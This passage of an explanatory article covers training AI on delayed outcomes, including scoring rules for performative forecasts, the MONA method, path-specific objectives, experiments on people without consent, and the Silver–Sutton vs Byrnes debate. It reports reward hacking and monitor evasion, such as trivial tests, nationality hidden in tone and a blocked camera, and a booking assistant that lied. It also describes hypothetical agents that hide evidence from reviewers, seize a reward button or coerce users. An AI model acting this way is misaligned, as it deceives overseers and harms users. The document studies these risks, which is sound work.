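In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own answer. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the manager gets a true forecast for the best option and chooses it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve that. Forecasts for the options not chosen may be wrong unless the manager sometimes picks other options at random.

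In Hudson's simulation, both the accuracy of a network trained this way, across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced steering that a network had already learned, and it did so faster than training on events the forecasts couldn't affect, at least when the competing forecasts differed slightly.

The proof assumes that both forecasters have access to the true probabilities. If one has more information than its rival about free delivery, it can expect to win by more when the manager chooses free delivery, so it again has an incentive to steer the manager toward that choice. Hudson leaves this case to future work.

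### Forecasting each possible response

Hudson's method relies on conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might respond. Such forecasts also resolve the Covid-19 case, in which no single forecast could be right. The model can forecast a 100% chance of a surge if the authorities do nothing and a 0% chance if they take measures, and both forecasts are correct whatever the authorities decide.

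*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses. If a forecast of a surge also makes people stay at home, the list has to include that response.

A correct forecast then exists, but a lone forecaster can still gain by steering people towards an option that is easier to predict. The paper proves more generally that, without restrictions on how people respond to forecasts, no ordinary proper scoring rule guarantees correct forecasts, even for the option they choose. In the proof, people choose the hard-to-predict option after an accurate forecast and the easier one after a particular false forecast, so the false forecast scores better.

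One of the paper's two solutions is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the client's decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the restaurant example, steering the manager to free delivery lowers the chance of retention by 25 percentage points, so the forecaster can't gain by steering if the bonus is less than 0.25. This method requires a formula for what the client wants and a known minimum gap between the options. If the formula is wrong, the forecaster has the same reason as any adviser to recommend easy goals.

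The other is to estimate the forecast's inaccuracy separately from the event's unpredictability, and to penalise only the inaccuracy. Suppose the website publishes a 75% forecast for each of 100 similar campaigns, and 65 succeed. The estimated inaccuracy is

(0.65 − 0.75)² − (0.65 × 0.35) / 99 ≈ 0.008

The second term corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero, so making campaigns more predictable no longer lowers the penalty. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each response, and many more for a precise estimate. This is feasible for crowdfunding campaigns or deliveries, but not for a war or a national election.

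### Rewarding one step at a time

These scoring rules don't help with an actor, which is supposed to change events. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, instead remove later outcomes from the reward. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each step earns

reward = immediate result + overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer's approval of a step is an estimate of how useful that step will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the step with everything that happened afterwards, but MONA does not.

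Suppose a model working for the wholesaler changes the customer database on day 10 so that a free sample will count as an order, then sends a sample on day 89. When the restaurant appeared active on day 90, ordinary training would reinforce both steps, even if nobody had noticed the trick. Under MONA, the day-90 result doesn't affect the reward for the database change. The model would learn to make the change only if, on day 10, the overseer thought it was a good idea.

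Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive to control anything after the current step. The model still has an incentive to win approval, including by misleading the overseer.

The MONA paper covers experiments on three tasks. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, which was graded on those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better.

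In another task, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

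The third task was a small grid game in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the program can block the camera with a box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the original project's released data for a neural-network version of this game:

| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
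|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is from Heath's own experiment, where simple trained classifiers replaced the ideal overseer. It comes from a single short run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The program failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance to cheat, and the 0% in that row is weak evidence about safety. But the result suggests that good approval may be hard to obtain.

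MONA fails if the approval is based on real results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by scoring each rewritten application on the decision a separate, frozen model made from it, and the model being trained again learned to encode nationality covertly in the text. This matters for delayed outcomes because checking what happened later is the obvious way to improve an overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues rank approval based on simulated outcomes as less safe for the same reason, which conflicts with the use of simulated hindsight in *RLHS*. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the answers the tests expect.

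MONA's main drawback is that the model can't discover good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA. The need may have grown since then. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

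### Ignoring some of the consequences

A trainer may want the model to learn from most later outcomes without rewarding it for changing one particular thing, such as what a customer believes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes calculating the reward as if the model had not influenced that thing.

In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. With a path-specific objective, the trainer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing doesn't increase the reward and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

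For the wholesaler, the protected part could be the chef's idea of how much stock a good restaurant needs. A model that talked the chef into overstocking would then be rewarded only for the sales it would have made if the chef's beliefs hadn't changed. The trainer has to estimate those sales, but the paper shows that experiments generally can't reveal such effects when they extend over more than one step, so the trainer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

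Removing the incentive doesn't always prevent the harm. The researchers tested path-specific objectives on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' study, where readers grow to like whatever they are shown. The objectives slowed the change in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat. The method is safe only if the part it protects can withstand unintended influence.

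### Separating the forecaster from the decision-maker

An organisation can also split the work, so that one model forecasts the result of each option and a person or another model chooses between them. The forecaster is then not rewarded for a good outcome, nor the decision-maker for an accurate forecast. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt mention a similar division in law, where judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

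This removes the forecaster's reason to favour options that keep the restaurant as a customer, but the forecaster still has a reason to favour options that are easy to predict. It therefore also needs training on archived data, hidden forecasts or a competitor. If the decision-maker is a model rewarded for keeping customers, it has all of an actor's incentives to influence outcomes.

The separation is also easy to undo. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker used two separate models, but the other model was rewarded based on the decision-maker's decisions and learned to steer them. A company could make a similar mistake by testing several pairs of models and keeping the pair that retained the most restaurants.

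| Remedy | Predictor | Adviser | Actor | What the model can still learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forecasts | Yes | No, unread advice has no effect to score | No | Outcomes of the hidden cases |
| Fixed pay with audits | Yes, if the auditor knows the truth | Only for its forecasts | No | The auditor's knowledge |
| Competing forecasters | Yes, for conditional forecasts | Yes, if it advises by forecasting each option | No | Outcomes of the chosen options |
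| Penalty for inaccuracy alone | Yes, if similar cases recur | Only for its forecasts | No | Groups of similar outcomes |
| MONA | Rarely needed | Yes | Yes | Immediate results and the overseer's foresight |
| Path-specific objectives | Possible | Yes | Yes | Outcomes, minus effects through the protected part |
| Separate forecaster and decision-maker | Yes, with another remedy | Yes, with another remedy | The decision-maker needs its own remedy | Depends on the remedies added |

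The less a remedy lets the reward depend on consequences, the less the model can learn from them. For a model that takes actions, MONA gives the strongest protection against multi-step schemes, but it also limits the model to what its overseer can foresee. Before the CAST trial, for example, many heart specialists would have approved of prescribing encainide and flecainide after a heart attack. A model trained on their approval would have learned to prescribe the drugs, and it could have learned not to only from data on the later deaths.

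## When is it acceptable to experiment on people to obtain outcome data?

Doctors learned about the later deaths in CAST because its investigators gave some patients the drugs and others a placebo, then followed both groups. Some patients died because they received the drugs in the trial, but the results gave doctors a reason to stop prescribing them to everyone else.

Random assignment gives cleaner outcome data about a language model's advice because it removes confounding, but it means that some people receive different outputs from others, perhaps worse ones, and that someone tracks these people for weeks or months. Training a model on live users is a constant experiment of this kind, because the model learns by trying varied answers.

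### Three experiments that caused an outcry

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether moods spread online (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). In one group, friends' posts that contained a positive word each had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden. A second group had negative posts hidden in the same way, and comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

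The average effect was tiny, but that doesn't rule out larger effects on a few people. The paper gives only one condition for inclusion, viewing Facebook in English.

Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them were based, decided that its ethics board had no role because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After the study drew criticism, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

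Koko is a free service where people ask other users for emotional support. In a brief experiment, it let helpers request drafts from OpenAI's GPT-3, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results in a January 2023 Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. Across about 30,000 messages, the AI-assisted ones received higher ratings than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But the ratings don't measure whether recipients got better, and the comparison is confounded because helpers chose which drafts to send.

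Critics of the thread accused Koko of experimenting on people without their consent. Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding. According to Gizmodo Australia, he said that Koko told people about its use of AI when they signed up and labelled each AI-assisted message as written with "Koko Bot". The outlet questioned how well Koko had informed them. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that Morris also argued that consent was unnecessary because users had accepted the standard agreement.

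The third experiment was deliberately secret. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had inferred from earlier posts. The third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

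Comments from the three AI versions won deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. However, the team randomised posts only among the AI versions, so the comparison with people could be confounded. It also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others had since disappeared from the forum. The randomised comparison between AI versions shows no clear benefit from profiling people, one of the most intrusive parts of the study.

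Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* found that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had consented.

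The draft describes the study as approved. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The university said this advice wasn't binding, and later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.

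### Is a test riskier than a release?

Companies change their products constantly without asking users. An A/B test gives two groups different versions and compares the results. Its defenders see it as an ordinary part of improving a product, and argue that giving everyone an untested version is no safer.

Releasing a change to everyone can hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality. Suppose an update raises the share of users in serious distress from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Releasing it to a million people would harm 1,000 more of them. By the sample-size rule of thumb, a test with 24,000 people in each group would harm about 24 people and would probably detect the problem.

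The test protects people only if it measures the harm, though, and OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not.

People often object to an experiment even when they accept both of the policies it compares. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Each participant rated one of three plans from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for printing the checklist on every doctor's badge, 4.35 for hanging it in every room, and 2.74 for randomly assigning patients to one or the other.

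Seven other scenarios gave weaker results. The table shows the percentage who objected to each plan. The "sum" column adds the percentages for the two policies.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Sum | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
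| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to choosing at random between a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert, even if they have nothing against randomness. In the table, objections to the experiment never clearly exceed the sum of objections to the two policies. Some people object to both policies, so the sum is an upper limit. Dietvorst and colleagues collected new ratings to estimate the overlap and calculated that people's less preferred policy would average 3.44 across the seven scenarios, about the same as the experiment's 3.48.

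This doesn't explain the hospital result, or the objection to a doctor randomly assigning patients to "drug A" or "drug B", since participants had no reason to prefer either drug. Dietvorst and colleagues reply that the experiment makes the doctor look unsure and perhaps like a lawbreaker. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, again found people who approved of both policies but not of an experiment comparing them. In 2023, another team called the aversion "neither generalizable nor robust", but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that this team had itself reproduced the original result. The aversion looks real in some medical scenarios, but how far it extends is disputed.

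Meyer told Nautilus in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, policies rest on the intuitions of whoever is in charge. Across four of the experiments, 18% of the participants who rated a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a policy applied to everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either. These responses are inconsistent if consent is only about what happens to a person, but they make more sense if being studied gives people a separate claim to be asked.

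### What a right to refuse would have changed

The opposing view is that researchers who study people must always get their consent, let them refuse and submit the study to independent review. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. With independent review, someone who doesn't need the results also judges the study.

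The usual defence of A/B tests doesn't justify Facebook's experiment, even though Facebook already filtered its news feed and tested changes to it. That defence compares a test with giving one of the versions to everyone, and Facebook is very unlikely to have hidden up to 90% of happy posts from all its users. Facebook could also have asked people first and still had enough participants. By the sample-size rule, detecting the main effect takes about 40,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000 in each, so nearly three-quarters could have refused.

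The defence fits Koko better because a person approved every message, help arrived sooner, and the company could plausibly have offered the tool to everyone. But its users were looking for mental health support and may have been in a poor position to study the terms of an experiment. They can see from a label that AI helped write a message, but the label doesn't give them a way to decline.

The defence doesn't apply to the Zurich experiment, because the researchers were not improving a product of their own. They argued instead that the topic was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) undercuts part of that argument. Its researchers randomly assigned participants who had given informed consent to an AI persuader, a human one or a neutral conversation, which provided the randomised comparison with people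 that the Zurich experiment lacked. However, these participants knew they were in a study, and the Zurich team wanted to avoid that artificial setting.

The forum's moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion without intervening in the forum, by using a downloaded copy of old discussions. For a live experiment, individual consent might not have been enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the Zurich comments, suggests also consulting the community, because covert AI can harm the whole forum. Members who never encountered a fake account may still trust other members less.

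Testing without specific consent is easiest to justify when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone and users would expect it to look at the outcome. A wholesaler comparing two delivery reminders meets both conditions, but one that secretly tests whether a false warning about shortages makes chefs order more does not.

### What the rules cover

American research ethics rests on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. It separates practice, which aims only to help a particular patient or client, from research, which aims to produce general knowledge. An activity that includes any research needs review. Outcome training makes this distinction harder to draw, because a company uses one customer's results to improve answers for others.

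Medicine has the same difficulty. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that hospitals may treat tests of small changes to usual care as quality improvement, and that an evaluation may not count as research just because it is randomised.

The US Common Rule turns the Belmont principles into requirements for research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. It generally requires informed consent and, for riskier studies, review by an independent board. A board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable without the waiver. Verma notes that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule.

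Even when a university takes part, its review may cover little of what happens to users. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers tested vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform. Their university's review board exempted the study and they did not seek consent, because Meta alone could identify the users and the researchers saw only totals.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies as well as universities. A company must tell people why it uses their personal data and have a legal ground for doing so, such as consent or, in some cases, its legitimate interests. Data about health, ethnicity or political opinions needs a stronger justification, such as explicit consent, with some exceptions for research. A company therefore needs a legal ground to follow a customer for 90 days to score a recommendation, even if the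 recommendation was harmless. Swiss law is separate, but Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, according to Swissinfo.

Medicine also requires equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Even with consent, it isn't acceptable to assign patients to care that doctors know to be inferior. At Penda's clinics, for example, trials have not settled whether the AI tool as a whole makes patients healthier, so there is equipoise about its overall effect. That uncertainty doesn't extend to hiding a correct warning that a dose is dangerous, but a trainer could randomise how the tool words the warning. Equipoise also limits exploration in live training, where a model may try answers with worse predicted outcomes to test whether the predictions are wrong.

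### What each protection costs in data

A trainer can ask for consent in layers, with general permission for minor tests at sign-up and a separate request for anything riskier. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), participants knew when they agreed that they might meet bots, but not which accounts were bots. If the wholesaler asks 1,000 restaurants and only 250 agree, the margin of error is twice what it would be with all 1,000. Randomising after they agree keeps the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to the restaurants that refused, which may include those in most trouble. People may also behave differently when they know about a study.

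A stopping rule sets out in advance when harm or a clear benefit will end the experiment. More frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With five checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. Experiments that stop early because of a striking result also tend to overestimate the effect.

Delayed outcomes weaken this protection. If 100 people join each day and half get a new version, 4,500 people will have received it before the first 90-day outcome is known. The trainer could watch an early measurement instead, but that measurement may not show the harm, as happened in CAST.

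Excluding vulnerable users reduces the immediate risk but leaves the trainer with no evidence about people whom the finished model may still advise. Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that tests most need to include these users. Identifying them can also require sensitive data. One alternative is to exclude certain situations instead. When OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep the ads away from topics such as mental health, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model*. Another alternative is to study the risk directly with volunteers. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* describes a trial, approved by an ethics board, that followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and measured loneliness and emotional dependence.

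Trainers can also limit randomisation to outputs that a reviewer considers acceptable. This safeguard depends heavily on the reviewer's standards. The Zurich team checked every comment and still posted as a rape victim. Screening removes the most extreme outputs, so the rest may differ less in their effects and take more cases to tell apart. Trainers also learn nothing about how the excluded outputs would have performed.

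*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining an experiment to participants afterwards when advance notice would distort the result. By then, it is too late for anyone to refuse to take part. If people can withdraw their data, those who were harmed may be the most likely to do so. Suppose a new version harms 100 of 1,000 people and the old one harms 50 of 1,000. If half of those harmed in each group withdraw and nobody else does, the apparent difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.7. The trainer can delete the withdrawn records, but a model already trained on them may still be influenced by them.

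## Should AI systems learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's learning should come from outcomes. Most of the models described so far learned first from human writing and were then adjusted with outcome rewards. David Silver, the lead researcher behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI agents to learn mainly from what happens when they act. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents trained this way will surpass human abilities.

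### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Human data also don't include proofs that nobody has found yet. An agent generates new data by acting, and these data become more advanced as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

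A proof checker returns a result almost immediately, but FutureWorld, which trains on 500 forecasting questions a day, would take almost 550 years to collect 100 million outcomes. The argument for learning mainly from consequences is therefore much stronger for mathematics and software than for medicine or business.

Silver and Sutton also object to the usual practice of basing rewards on human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a model's output without seeing its consequences. An expert who scores a cake recipe without tasting the cake can reward only what the expert already recognises as good, so a model gains nothing from producing a recipe that is better than it looks. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted, which is still human feedback but is based on a consequence. They call such rewards grounded, a term that also covers measurements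 such as exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues supports learning from consequences, since shoppers could tell the better assistant from the worse one only after they learned whether the products met their needs. AlphaZero also supports it, because it learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

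Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, and a language tutor might work with a student for years. Each would pursue a long-term goal, even through steps that bring no immediate benefit or a short-term loss. The agents would also learn a world model to predict the consequences of their actions, such as how a user's heart rate would change after a recommendation to join a gym.

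### Letting users shape the reward

An assistant that optimized only one measurement would not be useful for many tasks. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a separate neural network that calculates the reward from many measurements, depending on what the user asks for. If the user says "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and the network uses that report to adjust the combination.

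Suppose the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A plan that leads to 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 19 points a day, and one that leads to 8,000 steps and 8 hours earns 16, so the agent pushes the user to train hard. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network triples the weight on sleep. After this single complaint, the same daily measurements earn 29 and 32 points, so the agent learns to recommend the gentler plan.

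Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions could be more dangerous than today's systems. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for long periods, and an agent that stops reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits, though they do not claim that these guarantee safety. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or society changes, and it can notice when it is upsetting people. Users can correct a bad reward gradually, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

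### Why Byrnes expects the plan to fail

Steven Byrnes has worked for years on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience and need long-term goals, but he rejects the claim that user-guided rewards could steer it reliably. He expects the result to resemble a sociopath, an agent that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so and doesn't care whether people live or die.

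His argument starts with where concern for others comes from. Someone who sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. Most people also have innate social drives, so they want to fit in and be kind for its own sake. Language models acquire similar habits from their first stage of training, which teaches them to continue text as people would. An agent that learns only from consequences has neither the innate drives nor this training. It may understand very well what people feel without caring about them, just as a hunter can predict what an animal will do without caring about the animal.

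Good behaviour also doesn't show that such an agent cares. Byrnes points out that European colonists could have profited from trade with Native Americans but profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

He then applies this to the proposed rewards. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase recorded sleep, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. An agent whose goal is a good Spanish exam result in five years could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe or threaten the examiner.

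Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. In the fitness example, a shaker that records 40,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours earns 64 points under the corrected formula, twice as much as the gentle plan. The shaker scores higher than the gentle plan for any positive weight on steps. With no weight on steps, the agent can still gain by drugging the user. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", where a clever way to choose between rewards doesn't help because every choice is dangerous.

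User approval is also a measurement, so an agent could raise it by threatening users or changing what makes them happy. On a podcast, Silver suggested that an agent that supports human well-being would change its behavior as soon as its paperclip-making caused distress. Byrnes replies that the agent could also increase its reward by suppressing the signs of distress.

These examples don't prove that every possible reward fails. The reward network could do more than add up weighted measurements, and Byrnes says its description is vague and he may have misread it. He asks Silver and Sutton to write down a specific reward function and says he will then show how an agent could exploit it.

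Even a good reward might not produce the intended goals. Such agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug although taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that discourages drinking, in effect editing their own reward. This helps the alcoholic, but it would be a problem for a developer if an agent edited the reward meant to control it.

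A reward limited to the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. The MONA method rewards only what an overseer can foresee. Byrnes notes that its developers worry about strategies that people don't understand, while Silver and Sutton hope for them. He finds MONA too limiting. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind, but nobody knows how the human brain makes kindness rewarding.

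### What others answered

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that human feedback would solve the problem in these examples, because an agent would learn what people dislike long before it could coerce anyone. Byrnes replied that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still discovers when sacrificing the queen wins the game. He argued that an agent able to explore well enough to run a company would likewise discover when it does better by ignoring an early lesson.

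Another commenter thought that cheating would hold back AI's abilities. If agents learn to write convincing but wrong papers, developers can't build much better agents until they learn to specify rewards properly, which would also help with safety. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it had no way to cheat at the rules of Go.

Byrnes replied that developers could avoid most cheating by waiting. The owner could ask an agent to earn a billion dollars. The owner would press a reward button only after the money had arrived and somebody had checked how the agent earned it. This outcome reward, with its very long delay, would make the agent profitable until the agent could seize the button. It wouldn't produce trustworthy safety research, because people can find mistaken arguments persuasive, and a theory is much harder to check than a bank account.

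The commenter found this too slow and too dependent on human judges, but was more hopeful that people can check research they could not have done themselves. Byrnes also assumes developers will find an algorithm that can learn from such rare rewards, though he says nobody has invented one yet. Training on SMB Bench, where one quarter's profit reflects 90 days of decisions, illustrates the difficulty.

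Sutton has suggested in a talk that people who fear AIs that don't exist yet may be projecting hostility onto them. But in their essay, he and Silver reason about the algorithms of future agents to predict what those agents will be able to do, and Byrnes points out that the same reasoning can be applied to the agents' motives.

### Can people correct a wrong reward in time?

One commenter suggested that a defender of Silver might argue that developers will have time to correct mistakes before AI can do catastrophic damage, but did not endorse this argument. Such correction would work only if someone noticed the mistake and the agent did not prevent developers from fixing it.

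There is some evidence that developers can correct rewards with real results. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested a harmful idea early and gave their predictor the result, which kept the idea from dominating a model's research proposals.

Other cases are less encouraging. Positive user ratings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on user satisfaction to correct the reward, so it could miss the same kind of problem. When Williams and colleagues used a filter to stop a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

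Delayed outcomes make it harder to correct an AI system's reward, because users can't respond to harm that hasn't appeared yet. Silver and Sutton describe physical delays as a brake on AI, but the same delays would also slow the discovery of mistakes in its reward.

None of these cases shows what happens when an agent expects to be corrected. The booking assistant's new tactic emerged from training, and nothing suggests that the assistant planned around its developers' corrections. AlphaZero and AlphaProof provide no evidence either, because their developers had a correct reward from the start. Byrnes expects developers to keep fixing weak agents successfully for quite a while, so more such successes would fit both his view and Silver and Sutton's.

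A more capable agent might hide the paint shaker from the user because it would earn more points that way. Suppose the fitness agent earns 64 points a day from the shaker and 32 from the gentle plan, and plans 100 days ahead. If the user finds the shaker after 10 days and removes it, the agent earns 10 × 64 + 90 × 32 = 3,520 points. If the shaker stays hidden, the agent earns 100 × 64 = 6,400. An agent that cared only about today's points would earn 64 either way, so it would have no reason to hide the shaker. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years, so they can't rely on short-sightedness to keep those agents safe.

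The calculation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present reward. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent's overall goal could instead be good user feedback, with the measurements only a means to it. Such an agent would welcome a better formula for fitness because that formula would lead to better feedback. But the agent would then have a reason to control the feedback, as Byrnes objects in a footnote of his own.

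He is right that the proposal gives no reason to expect a capable agent to accept correction, but he has not shown that resistance is inevitable. Researchers could test whether an agent resists by training it in a simulated world where it can hide evidence from reviewers. In one version, the reviewers would change the reward whenever they saw cheating, and in the other they would change it on fixed dates regardless of what they saw. If the agent hid more evidence in the first version, it would be acting to avoid correction.

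One commenter said the most dangerous time for correction to fail is after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate safety research. Early failures might serve as a warning, but Byrnes expects companies to train away the visible symptoms and assume they have solved the problem.

### Does learning from experience mean maximising reward?

Reinforcement learning may not produce an agent that pursues reward. One commenter suggested that it could instead produce an agent with a collection of habits, attractions and aversions, which is what human values often seem to be. Such an agent might not follow a consistent plan in a new situation.

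Byrnes agrees that agents needn't want the reward signal itself. He expects them to want whatever has usually come just before it. An agent rewarded when someone presses a button might therefore value the button being pressed, and refuse to short-circuit the wire behind it because that would destroy what it values. But it would still try to take control of the button. He thinks an agent that is callous by habit is about as dangerous as one that is callous by calculation.

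The same commenter later proposed that an agent can care about the world only if that concern comes from outside its own reward learning, as it does for people, who inherit it from evolution and culture. This would be a reason to keep training models partly to imitate people. Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through rewards, such as an innate fear of heights that teaches people to avoid cliffs.

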